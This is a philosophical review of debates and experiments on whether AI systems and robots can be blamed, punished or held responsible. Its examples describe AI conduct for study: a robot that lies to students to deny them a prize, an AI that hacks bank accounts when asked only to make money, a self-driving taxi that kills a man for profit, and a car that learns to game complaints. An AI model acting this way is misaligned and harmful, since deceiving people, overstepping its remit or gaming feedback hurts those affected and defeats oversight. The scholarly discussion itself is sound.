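Champagne also thinks human culture is unlikely to accept that artificial agents can be responsible. He notes that *Star Trek* devoted an episode to whether the android Data deserved praise and blame, while everyone took it for granted that the alien Worf did. But Worf behaves much like a short-tempered human, and viewers may have been responding to his behavior rather than to the fact that he is biological.

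### Tigard's answer

In his second paper, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard agrees that AI systems are too different from us to have the responsibility we ascribe to one another. He maintains that our attitudes and practices come first and can adapt. He thinks we should look for responsibility mainly in human communities and the relationships that hold them together, even now that those communities include artificial agents.

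This answers part of Champagne's case. The woman in Quebec deceived people about what she was, but Tigard says openly what machines lack, so people can follow his proposal without mistaking a machine for an adult. He also doesn't claim that blame can create mental states, so the spy example doesn't refute him.

Some of Tigard's other replies are weaker. Champagne writes that once a jury has found someone guilty, that person is guilty and was guilty all along. Tigard thinks this makes guilt depend on the verdict and so supports his own side. But Champagne assumes that the jury inquired properly and adds that human judgment is always fallible, so he seems to mean that a good verdict discovers guilt that was already there.

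Champagne also says that the property view has been around too long to dislodge easily, and Tigard answers by pointing to Strawson's enormous influence. But Shoemaker opens *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, which Tigard cites, by observing that the part of Strawson's lecture most people reject is the idea that responsibility depends on our responses. Strawson's influence therefore doesn't show that even philosophers have given up the property view.

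Tigard doesn't explain why restricting or retraining a machine is a way of holding it responsible, and this is the main gap in the argument. We don't say that a mechanic who repairs a car's brakes has held the car to account. Tigard does mention research on machines that recognise human emotions, including Amazon's work on Alexa. A robot that detected a mother's anger and changed its behaviour would be responding to her in a way that brakes can't. But, like Horowitz's dogs, it might be responding only to the anger and not to having done wrong. A K5 that stopped whenever someone screamed would be safer, but it would stop just as quickly for a scream that had nothing to do with what it had done.

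### Punishment without suffering

Sparrow thinks machines can't be responsible because they can't be punished. In his view, someone is responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing or rewarding them, and punishment requires a target that can suffer, so repairing a car doesn't punish it.

Sparrow considers how an army might try to punish an intelligent weapon. If the weapon had something like desires, the army could frustrate them by docking its wages, locking it up, sending shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. This might satisfy people's wish for revenge. But a grieving relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough wouldn't accept the answer that its gears needed oil, or that it could no longer play chess online. As a test, Sparrow supposes that we punish the weapon and then learn that another one nearby dropped the bomb. If we had really punished it, we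 would feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it something.

The K5 fails this test. If Knightscope's account is correct, the boy ran into a robot that was moving to avoid him, and the shopping centre took machine 13 out of service for something it hadn't done. Someone might then owe Knightscope an apology for the bad publicity, but nobody would owe the machine one.

Sparrow adds that a machine that passed the test would defeat the purpose of building robot soldiers, because its death would matter as much as a human soldier's. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls the broader worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and thinks Sparrow develops it most fully.

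Tigard replies by appealing to the good effects of punishment. He says that some who are punished "suffer the consequences" even if they can't experience suffering as an adult does, and he notes that we fine companies, which are also unlikely to respond as Sparrow requires. Champagne objects that Tigard is using "suffer" in a different sense. A robot can suffer a loss of power, as a bridge can suffer damage, without feeling anything. Comparing robots to companies doesn't remove this difficulty, because a fine usually hurts somebody who owns or works for the company.

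Whether punishment needs suffering depends on what the punishment is for. Retribution probably does need it, since its point is to make a wrongdoer undergo something she minds. Deterrence seems not to, though Sparrow suggests in a note that it does. A chess program avoids losing its queen without dreading the loss, and a machine that couldn't reach its goal while switched off might avoid whatever got it switched off. Sparrow is less sure about rehabilitation, which he says may or may not require suffering, depending on what it takes to motivate someone to change. An engineer can retrain a robot without motivating it, so Sparrow's note is compatible with Tigard's proposal.

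*No One to Blame* (2026) takes a stronger position, that AI systems have no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions, and that better engineering won't change this. The claim about learning is false if learning from a sanction means behaving differently afterwards, because developers routinely train AI systems by rewarding some outputs and not others. It is more plausible if learning from a sanction means understanding it as a response to something one did wrong.

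Another problem for Tigard is that good effects can justify sanctions against those who did nothing wrong. He acknowledges the criticism that such accounts may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else. CNN reported that the toddler's small size appeared to have confused the K5. If so, Knightscope had as much reason to correct every other K5, including those that had never touched anyone, as to correct machine 13. Correcting them all would be a sensible safety measure, but it would be strange as a punishment for what machine 13 did.

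### The objective attitude

Fabio Tollon, who wrote the survey of responsibility gaps with Oimann, thinks we should take Strawson's objective attitude toward AI systems. In his view, machines are exempt from blame and not merely excused.

Tollon distinguishes two kinds of anger. Suppose your phone reports an error as you are buying running shoes in a sale, and you miss the discount. It makes sense to be angry that the phone has frustrated your plans, but not to want revenge on it, because it hasn't disregarded your interests. Tollon admits that people may go on feeling an emotion after deciding that it is unfitting, so he doesn't expect his argument to stop them from feeling vengeful towards a phone.

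He then argues that current machines have none of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. They aren't attributable, because they care about nothing and any values they stand for come from their designers. They aren't answerable, because they can give technical explanations but can't make judgments or justify them. If a doctor follows a diagnostic program's advice, the doctor makes the judgment. And machines aren't accountable, because they can't weigh other people's interests or see things from another's point of view.

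This is the kind of argument Strawson asks for, because it rests on what machines can't do. It works well for the K5, which had lasers and sonar but no concept of a foot. It works less well for today's language models, which can compare options, defend a recommendation and describe how a decision would affect each person involved. They may do all this without caring about anyone, but it is no longer enough to say that they offer only technical explanations. Tollon's argument therefore has to rely more on their lack of care and consciousness. He says he needs only the claim that no AI system is conscious yet, and he leaves open whether one could be.

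Tollon is more sympathetic to another of Tigard's ideas, "technological answerability", which requires only that a machine recognise when people want an answer and give them a useful one. A streaming service, for instance, could tell you it recommended a film because you had watched a similar one, or because a sponsor had paid. Tollon thinks such answers might satisfy people without making the machine morally responsible. He also worries that companies could use satisfying answers to play down ethical problems in their products.

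He and Tigard could agree about almost everything that should happen to a K5. Someone who takes the objective attitude toward a robot can still manage or train it, and Tigard's sanctions do no more than that. People can therefore impose them while exempting the robot from blame.

The two philosophers still disagree about whether to call this accountability. The word matters in practice because people who thought that retraining the robot had held it to account might feel less need to ask anything of Knightscope. The company did answer to the family, at least in part. It publicly apologised for what it called a "freakish accident" and invited them to its headquarters to meet the team and learn how the robot worked. Teng told CNN she didn't know whether her son was ready, because he would probably start crying when he saw the robot.

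## The self-driving car and the uses of blame

Tollon exempts current machines from blame because they don't care about anyone. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming a machine can make sense even if it isn't blameworthy. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Suppose this car speeds over a crossing and knocks down a woman who had just stepped onto it. Would there be any point in blaming the car?

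They leave open exactly what blame is. It can be an angry shout, a resentment that nobody voices, or a calm decision to unfriend someone online. Their argument has two premises:

1. Blame does several valuable things.
2. If blame would still do enough of these things when aimed at a new kind of target, we have a pro tanto reason to extend it to that kind of target.

They argue that blaming AI systems would serve enough of the uses of blame. This gives us a reason to blame the car, but not necessarily a sufficient one. They limit the argument to minimal intentional agents, and assume that many existing AI systems already qualify.

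### Six things blame can do

The table lists the six functions they discuss and their verdict on each. The last column applies the same reasoning to a storm that blows a tree onto the woman.

| Function | What blame does | With the car | With a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Makes the guilty suffer as they deserve | No | No |
| Changing behaviour | Leads the target to act better | Yes, if it can learn from blame | No |
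| Moral conversation | Gets people discussing what was wrong | Yes, at least among ourselves | Perhaps, among ourselves |
| Protest | Stands up for the victim | Yes | Perhaps |
| Signalling | Shows others what we value | Yes | Perhaps |
| Managing relationships | Adjusts what we expect of the target | Yes | Only in that we can move away |

Altehenger and Menges reject retribution because they don't think harming the guilty is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm a car, which presumably feels nothing. People may still want retribution. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that conditions are right for the public to want AI systems formally punished.

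Blame could change the car's behaviour in two ways. The car might record complaints and pass them to a human supervisor, who would adjust its priorities where the complaints seemed justified. Or it might train on many examples of blame and then correct itself. It might even learn better than a person, since it wouldn't resolve to slow down and then give in to temptation, or blame the pedestrian in return. But the result depends on who complains. A car that learned from all the blame it received might end up driving faster, because a passenger who is late for a flight can rate the ride but the woman on the crossing can't.

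### Blaming people who can't hear

The car may not be able to discuss what it did. Altehenger and Menges wrote that the AI systems of the time couldn't explain or justify their decisions, though this is less clearly true of today's language models. But they don't think the car has to take part in the discussion. We still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, although most of them are long dead, and this helps us recognise moral reasons and avoid acting as they did. Similarly, people can protest against a dictator who will never hear about it. Altehenger and Menges quote Talbert, who thinks such protest is largely for the protesters and their fellow sufferers.

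Signalling doesn't require the person being blamed to listen either. If you angrily tell a colleague that his racist joke was out of line, you also show the person he mocked that you are on their side, and show everyone else what kind of person you are. You can do much of this even after he has left the room.

These examples show that the target of blame needn't listen, but not that it needn't be responsible. The slaveholders knew that the people they whipped were in pain, and they could have stopped. They can't answer us now that they are dead, but they were still responsible for what they did. A closer precedent would be a target that had never been responsible for anything. Yellow fever killed people in the same period, and we can regret those deaths and discuss how to prevent others, but we don't protest against the virus.

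The case of the tourist whom Chinese television accuses of spying better supports Altehenger and Menges's view. The viewers who blame him stand up for their country, show their neighbours that they are loyal and discuss what is wrong with spying, although he has done nothing wrong. So blame can serve these functions even when its target isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges can add that blaming the tourist is still wrong because it harms him, and that this objection doesn't apply to the car.

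But the viewers believe he is guilty. According to Altehenger and Menges, blame is a good signal partly because it is almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. If we decided that the car wasn't blameworthy and kept blaming it for the sake of the benefits, our anger would be closer to a performance, and observers would learn less from it. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, suggests that resentment between people may prevent wrongdoing better when it is authentic, and that authentic resentment may depend on believing that the wrongdoer ought to have acted otherwise. Some of the usefulness of blame may therefore depend on our thinking it is fitting.

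In *Should We Blame AI?*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Ethical Theory Review, Cokelet discussed the argument and objections to it with the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. One possible objection draws on her earlier work about people. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) counts her among the philosophers who think that blame challenges a moral claim implicit in what someone did. A driver who deliberately speeds over a crossing acts as if the people on it didn't matter, and when we blame him, we insist that they do. The car probably makes no such claim. A bus timetable that leaves drivers too little time to slow down also puts speed above safety. We object to the timetable, but we blame whoever wrote it.

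### Butlers, charities and pets

Unlike a timetable, the car makes decisions, and this matters for the last function. Altehenger and Menges take that function from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone is, roughly, judging that they have damaged your relationship with them and changing your attitude toward them accordingly. On his view, anything can be a party to such a relationship if it can make decisions and can meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. Altehenger and Menges compare AI systems to three such parties.

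The first is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who believes that a butler must take the utmost care over the staff plan. In the imagined case, he becomes careless and his employer gives the task to someone else. In a second version, an AI system has his job and starts to put searching for online bargains ahead of the staff plan, until its users order a new system. The two reactions look alike, but the employer might also take the task away from a butler who was losing his sight, and that wouldn't be blame. He blames Stevens because Stevens could have taken care and didn't bother, whereas ordering a new AI system seems more like replacing a faulty dishwasher.

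The other party can be an organisation, such as a charity, rather than a human being. During the Euro 2020 football tournament, a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a stadium in Munich and injured two spectators. A donor might reasonably have responded by giving less for a while and sending a critical email. (Scanlon's own example is taking away a ferry company's licence after an accident.) But Greenpeace, unlike an AI system, has members who can understand the criticism.

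Altehenger and Menges expect this reply and turn to pets, which aren't made up of people. If your dog bites you, you may want to play with it less. Like the car, the dog can break a rule without understanding why it matters. But this is the least convincing example of blame. You might also want to play less with a dog that smells, without blaming it for the smell. And if you keep away from a dog that bites, you may simply be managing a risk, which is part of what Strawson calls the objective attitude. Our reactions look less like blame the more their target resembles the car.

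Someone who accepts Scanlon's broad definition can still count these reactions as blame. The relationship function then extends easily to the car, but this conclusion is less surprising than it first seemed, because few people would deny that we should stop relying on a car that runs people over.

### Could we blame a storm?

The second premise covers any kind of target, so we can test it on the storm. The injured woman's neighbours could shout at the sky that she didn't deserve this. Shouting would stand up for her and show that they cared, and it wouldn't hurt the storm. If this is enough to give blame a point, we have a reason to blame the storm.

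Restricting the argument to minimal intentional agents rightly excludes the storm. We object to the car's order of priorities, and a storm has no priorities. People can object to the priorities of a council that neglected its trees, but then they are blaming the council rather than the storm.

Even with this restriction, the argument covers a great deal. A shark has goals and a rough picture of its surroundings, and one that attacks a swimmer puts feeding above her safety. Going on television to blame the shark would show solidarity with her and wouldn't hurt the shark. The argument therefore seems to give us some reason to blame sharks, and perhaps even List's thermostat.

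Altehenger and Menges call it an open question whether it makes sense to blame toddlers or many animals. But if their argument works, it seems to imply that it does, at least when the target won't notice. They could accept this, because a pro tanto reason can be very weak. They would then need to say how strong the reason to blame the car is, and we can't work that out from the six functions.

### Blame without blameworthiness

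Altehenger and Menges agree that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. Blaming people who aren't blameworthy is usually unfair because it hurts them. If blame can't hurt the car, they argue, we lose one of the main reasons not to blame it.

They accept that blaming the car may distract people from a designer or company that is at fault, and that this could outweigh the reason to blame the car. But sometimes there may be nobody else to blame, or the real culprit may be elsewhere when a quick response is important. A passer-by who shouts at the car immediately shows the woman on the crossing that someone is on her side, though he could also show this by calling an ambulance.

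Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, find a different use for blame. They deny that AI systems can be responsible, but think people's complaints about them help show what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. If witnesses say they have no idea why the car didn't stop, its designers may have failed to make it transparent. If passengers say they couldn't make it stop, people may have too little control over it. If everyone says no car should ever do such a thing, it has broken a shared moral rule, and fixing the software may not be enough.

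The main example is a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm called nH Predict. Patients' families allege that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew it was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says that the algorithm was only a guide and that people made every decision. A patient who complains that a computer overruled her doctor may be wrong about who decided, but investigators can use her complaint to work out what to ask. Institutions therefore have a reason to listen when people blame an AI system, although this doesn't give anyone a reason to start blaming one.

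### The ruthless taxi

None of these uses of blame shows that the car deserves it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems could deserve blame, but only in the sense of attributability. Blaming an agent in this sense means judging it badly because of what it did and disapproving of its conduct. It doesn't involve resentment or justify punishment.

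They imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time he could spend earning. It is dark and his passengers are deep in conversation, so nobody will find out if he runs the man over, and he does. We would call Travis ruthless. They then imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi that also aims only at profit, detects the same circumstances and does the same thing. If Travis is blameworthy because he was indifferent to the man's life, why isn't Tesber?

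Altehenger and colleagues argue that a machine can be indifferent in a literal sense, not only a metaphorical one. They draw on the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain caring as intrinsic desire, or wanting something for its own sake. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, an agent is blameworthy if its behaviour is explained by an intrinsic desire for something bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people, so it may be blameworthy in the second way.

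This only works if Tesber can have desires. Arpaly and Schroeder also have a theory of desire, which they call the reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Her smile triggers a learning signal in Louis that strengthens the link between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to do the same next time. According to this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way. How the smile feels to him isn't part of the definition.

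Many AI systems learn from rewards. If a rise in profit strengthens whatever processes in Tesber led to it, then on this theory Tesber wants profit. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber also has desires under theories that define them by how they lead to action. It probably has none if desires require feelings, although they say we can't be sure until we know what feelings depend on.

On a strict reading of the reward theory, a machine loses its desires when its learning is switched off. Developers often train a system with rewards and then switch off the learning before they release it. The released system no longer responds to profit with a learning signal, so it no longer wants profit, though it did during training. Someone who finds this absurd might prefer to define Tesber's desires by what it does.

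The reward theory is also a problem for the claim that blame can't harm a car. Altehenger and Menges accept that something can be harmful because it frustrates desires, but they see no reason to think that blame would frustrate an AI system's desires. Yet if engineers rewarded a car in training for avoiding blame, the theory implies that the car would want to avoid blame. The more effectively blame changed the car's behaviour, the harder it would be to call blame harmless. Altehenger and Menges could reply that frustrating a desire harms only a being that can feel, but their argument would then depend on a claim about feelings as well as desires.

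### Rain, aliens and toddlers

Tesber's lack of concern also has to explain what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a harvest that failed because the rain didn't come. The crops also wouldn't have failed if aliens had given eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would say they failed because aliens didn't do this. The difference is that the rain could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and that it would then have spared the man.

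They use the same idea to avoid blaming dogs and toddlers, who couldn't easily have had such a sophisticated desire. (If the theory did imply that they were blameworthy, Altehenger and colleagues wouldn't be very troubled, because the blame amounts only to disapproval.)

This test makes it too easy for Tesber to escape blame. If its manufacturer had designed it so rigidly that nobody could have given it any concern for pedestrians, then by this standard it would no longer be blameworthy for running them over. The test also fits badly with psychopathy. Altehenger and colleagues point out that many philosophers think people with psychopathy can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if a man's lack of concern has deep biological causes, perhaps he couldn't easily have had that concern either.

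Much like Courtenage, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals and values. Altehenger and colleagues answer, as Shoemaker would, that Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so. But this doesn't show that Tesber is ruthless in the first place.

There is reason to doubt that it is. Travis knows that the man in the lane has a life to lose, and drives over him anyway. Tesber has detected a man, but nothing in the example suggests that it understands what being run over would mean for him. If it doesn't, it seems less like Travis than like a dog that bites a child without understanding that the child's pain matters. *Can AI systems have free will?* holds that responsibility requires moral cognition as well as the ability to choose and act. Altehenger and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that AI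 systems can make moral judgments, so they have to deny that attributability requires the ability to make them.

Carissa Véliz goes further and holds that algorithms have no desires or quality of will because they aren't sentient. Altehenger and colleagues reject this but don't discuss it in detail. They would also extend praise to machines. On their account, a healthcare robot with an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will when it helped a patient, even if, unlike the elephant with her dying companion, it felt nothing.

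### Robots that follow the rules

Altehenger and colleagues try to show that a machine can have a quality of will. Gogoshin's 2021 account does not require a machine to have one, because she thinks our practices of blame and praise track and shape behaviour much more than they do motives.

Suppose a friend promises to help you move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He already knew he should keep his promises, so your resentment doesn't teach him this. According to Gogoshin, your resentment works by making him feel bad. This gives him a new reason to turn up next time, but one that has little to do with why promises matter. She compares this to programming. We also rarely ask people why they behaved well, and we often praise someone for being helpful when he was only trying to impress the neighbours.

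Gogoshin concludes that being responsible means being able to behave reliably in line with moral norms. On her view, a robot that can do this would be responsible and belong to the moral community, even if it felt nothing. She doesn't think this alone would entitle it to the rights that people have because they are sentient.

Blame can be a judgement of someone's motives, even though behaviour is our only evidence of them. Similarly, a doctor may detect an infection only from a patient's fever, but she is treating the infection. You stop resenting the passenger who trod on your foot once you learn that she stumbled.

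Gogoshin's view also gives surprisingly little support to blaming the self-driving car. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. A car that consistently puts speed above safety would presumably lack it too. A normally careful car might have it, so her view better supports holding that car responsible for a rare lapse.

She concedes that a robot can't feel guilty or accept forgiveness, so its victims might be left with a "blame vacuum". But she notes that victims often get no satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, for example when the wrongdoer has an addiction or a mental disorder. In both cases she would like institutions to make amends on behalf of those who can't.

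Gogoshin earlier argued that robots can be responsible, but in her 2024 paper she assumes that AI systems can't be, and asks whether we would lose anything valuable if we couldn't blame them. She doubts it, because blame often fails to do what its defenders expect. One of her examples, from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. The company used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes, so they hid small defects, which grew into large ones. Its cars improved greatly after it began to treat reported problems as useful information.

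Gogoshin would therefore put less effort into blame after an accident and more into control beforehand. Before anyone deployed an AI system, the people it affects would need to know what it does and how often it fails, and to agree that it serves a public purpose. Pedestrians would have a say in the car's priorities before it reached the crossing.

This challenges the first premise of Altehenger and Menges's argument, that blame does valuable things. They could reply that a car wouldn't hide its mistakes out of shame, so blaming it avoids some of the damage that blame does to people. But its engineers might hide its mistakes if they expected the public to blame them as well. And a car that learned to avoid complaints might learn to speed only on streets where few people complain, rather than to drive safely.

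## Experiments on blaming machines

Arguments about what blaming a machine would achieve assume that people are inclined to do it. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an early test in which a robot denied 40 students a prize they had won.

The robot, a humanoid called Robovie, spent about fifteen minutes with each student. It shook hands, talked about bonsai trees and complimented the student's shoes. It then ran a game in which anyone who spotted at least seven listed items in two minutes would win $20. Every student found enough, but Robovie announced that they had found only five. If they objected, it replied that it never made mistakes like that and that it was responsible for the decision. (A researcher in another room was secretly controlling it.)

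Most of the students argued with Robovie, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists some of their accusations, including "You're lying!" and "I think you rigged the test." In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least somewhat accountable. They held it less accountable than a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that kept their change.

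Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, adds that half the students thought Robovie was conscious and about 30% thought it had emotions. About three-quarters thought they could forgive it, which is odd, because fewer held it accountable. One student's comment may explain this. The student said forgiving Robovie would be easy, as it is when a dog gets mud all over the furniture, because you can tell yourself he's just a dog. That sounds more like exempting the dog from blame than forgiving it.

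The sample was small, and Robovie may have prompted some of the blame by insisting it was responsible. But unlike most later participants, these students had a personal grievance.

### A robot, a company and a farm worker

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people treat machines as they treat companies. The 513 participants, in the United States, read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Across twelve versions of the story, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". He either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and the season is either so dry that many people fall ill or so wet that nobody does. Each participant read one version and rated Jarvis on seven-point scales.

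Participants' judgments depended most on whether the agent knew about the pollution. Participants thought the employee, the firm and the robot had all acted wrongly if they knew about it, but not if they didn't. They blamed the firm about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people say that a robot "knew" something only in the loose sense in which a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. They also offered participants more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information", but participants didn't prefer it for the robot. However, participants had already read in the story that Jarvis knew, so they may just have been accepting that description.

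The strangest result was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once someone is hurt, people focus less on the robot and look for a human who is really responsible. If so, a robot that learned from blame might learn to prefer the more harmful option. But the result needs replication, because only about 43 people read each version. The effect was barely statistically significant for the robot that knew about the pollution, and not significant for the one that didn't.

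### Judges and bail programs

"Responsible" can mean several things, so Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight kinds of responsibility separately. They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where a program called COMPAS had estimated each defendant's risk of reoffending. In one experiment, 200 participants considered a judge who followed bail advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, 194 participants considered bail decisions made by either the program or a judge. Each participant saw eight cases, four involving the program.

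Participants blamed the program and the human judges about equally. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of the eight measures, so participants were reluctant to blame either. They praised the judges considerably more than the program for making decisions, and assigned them more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task.

Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether human or program, should justify its advice or decision. In Shoemaker's terms, they wanted the program to be answerable much more than they wanted to blame it.

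### Automated cars

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the man in the driver's seat. Neither he nor the car had braked. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether people tend to blame the human in such cases.

Participants read about cars with a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a human or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver is on a safe course, but the backup takes over and swerves into a pedestrian. People blamed the backup about equally whether it was human or machine. In the other kind, the main driver is heading toward a pedestrian and the backup fails to step in. Both have made a mistake, and people blamed a machine less than the human who shared the car with it.

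The first study analysed answers from 786 people. The average rating for a machine as main driver was 68 when the backup was another machine but 57 when the backup was a human, even though the main driver had done the same thing in both cases. A second study found a similar drop, from 76 for a fully automated car to 60 for a machine with a human backup. A third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, found no difference between human and machine.

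Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) seem to contradict this in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two studies, they compared automated cars with human drivers in situations of varying difficulty. Difficulty affected how much people blamed both, but they blamed the automated cars more regardless.

The two results may be compatible, because the comparisons differ. Awad and colleagues' main finding concerns cases where a human and a machine both make mistakes in the same car. Franklin and colleagues compared a car that drives itself with a car that a human drives. Awad and colleagues also found that people blamed a machine more when it drove alone, with no human driver to share the blame.

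The choice of measure may matter too. Awad and colleagues' rating for the machine averaged ratings for the car and for the company behind it, so it doesn't show how much people blamed the car itself. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

### Who hacked the bank?

More recent results also conflict. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite work from 2025 in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans, held AI more responsible in everyday collaboration, and judged AI and humans about equally in healthcare.

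Their own five experiments suggest that blame depends heavily on who chose the harmful act. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average, and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, with about 160 people, those who read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts blamed the user much more than the AI.

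*Who is responsible?* describes earlier findings that fit with this. Participants blamed a robot almost as much as a human when researchers presented the robot as autonomous, but only about as much as environmental factors otherwise.

Carro and Lagnado's third experiment, with another 160 people, swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. The table compares the average blame people assigned to a human and an AI in the same role.

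| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on the other's instructions | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when told only to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every row, people blamed the human more than the AI for doing the same thing. Yet they blamed an AI that chose to hack the accounts more than the user who had only asked it for money. Whether people blame machines more than humans can therefore depend on whether the machine is compared with a human who does the same thing or with a human involved in the same event.

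The fourth experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. This lowered people's ratings of the user, especially one who had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People evidently don't divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone involved. The result also complicates the explanation of the car studies, since adding another human doesn't always reduce blame for the machine.

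In the last experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The average blame rating for a user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The user did the same thing in both cases, and how engineers divide up their software shouldn't affect how much blame the user deserves. At least one of the ratings must therefore be a poor guide to how much the user deserves.

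### The retribution gap

People may also want to punish a machine. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,315 US residents about a harmful act by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. Participants rated the agent on four-point scales, which, judging by the averages, probably ran from 0 to 3.

| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
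|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much to punish it | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines to some extent, although they thought machines were barely aware of what they had done. On average, they also doubted that punishment would deter a machine or achieve retribution. They opposed letting machines own assets, which a court could take as compensation, or have physical independence, which imprisonment would take away. A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar answers.

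Participants thought machines could learn from their wrongdoing, and Lima and colleagues suggest this may be why participants wanted to punish them. Their data give little support to this explanation. Participants who expected punishment to deter the machine or achieve retribution wanted more of it, but those who thought the machine could reform did not. Opinions varied widely, and many participants did not want to punish machines at all.

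In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a similar conflict, which he called the retribution gap. When people are harmed, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. If a machine caused the harm, it isn't culpable in the way retribution requires, and there may be no human who deserves punishment either. People then want to punish someone but have no fitting target. Danaher's gap depends partly on this desire to punish, whereas a responsibility gap could exist without it.

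Accepting responsibility and fixing the problem may not close the retribution gap. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* recounts that Google accepted partial responsibility after one of its automated cars hit a bus in 2016, and that both Google and Tesla promised software updates after their crashes that year. An update might prevent another crash, but it doesn't punish anyone. Stuart and Kneer cite Danaher on the fear that people will turn to scapegoating or even vigilantism.

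Danaher's critics doubt that the gap is as serious as he claims. Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their retributive intuitions. Sætra argues that a conflict between those intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises legal or moral institutions.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* describes a related "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to harm by an AI system leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. Punishing the developer may not help, because victims can't choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. Punishing the machine may not help either, if most people share the doubts of Lima and colleagues' participants.

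Lima and colleagues think their findings agree with Danaher's account. The findings show that many people want to punish machines, but not that the motive is retribution. Without a test like the one in the shark experiments, it is hard to tell how much of that desire is retributive.

### Do the answers express resentment?

Someone who reads about polluted groundwater in an online survey has not been wronged, so she has nothing to resent. At most she feels indignation on behalf of the people who fell ill. She may feel nothing and move a slider to the position that seems right.

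She may also take "blame" to mean little more than "cause". Awad and colleagues asked about both, found no significant difference between the answers and combined them. But people can distinguish the two when they have a reason to. When the AI hacked bank accounts on the user's instructions, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated it 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame.

Stories can also stipulate facts that philosophers dispute. Readers who are told that Jarvis "knows" about the pollution and makes his own decisions don't have to judge whether a robot could do either. Their answers show how they would treat a machine if those things were true of it. In real life, people have to judge for themselves what a machine knows, and the mother whose child was hit by the security robot had to work out what kind of thing it was.

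Behaviour is better evidence than a rating, especially when people lose something by acting. *Till I can get my satisfaction* describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which people found that a computer program had given them an unfair share of a joint fund. They were willing to give up some of their own money if that meant the computer got less too. This looks like resentment, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

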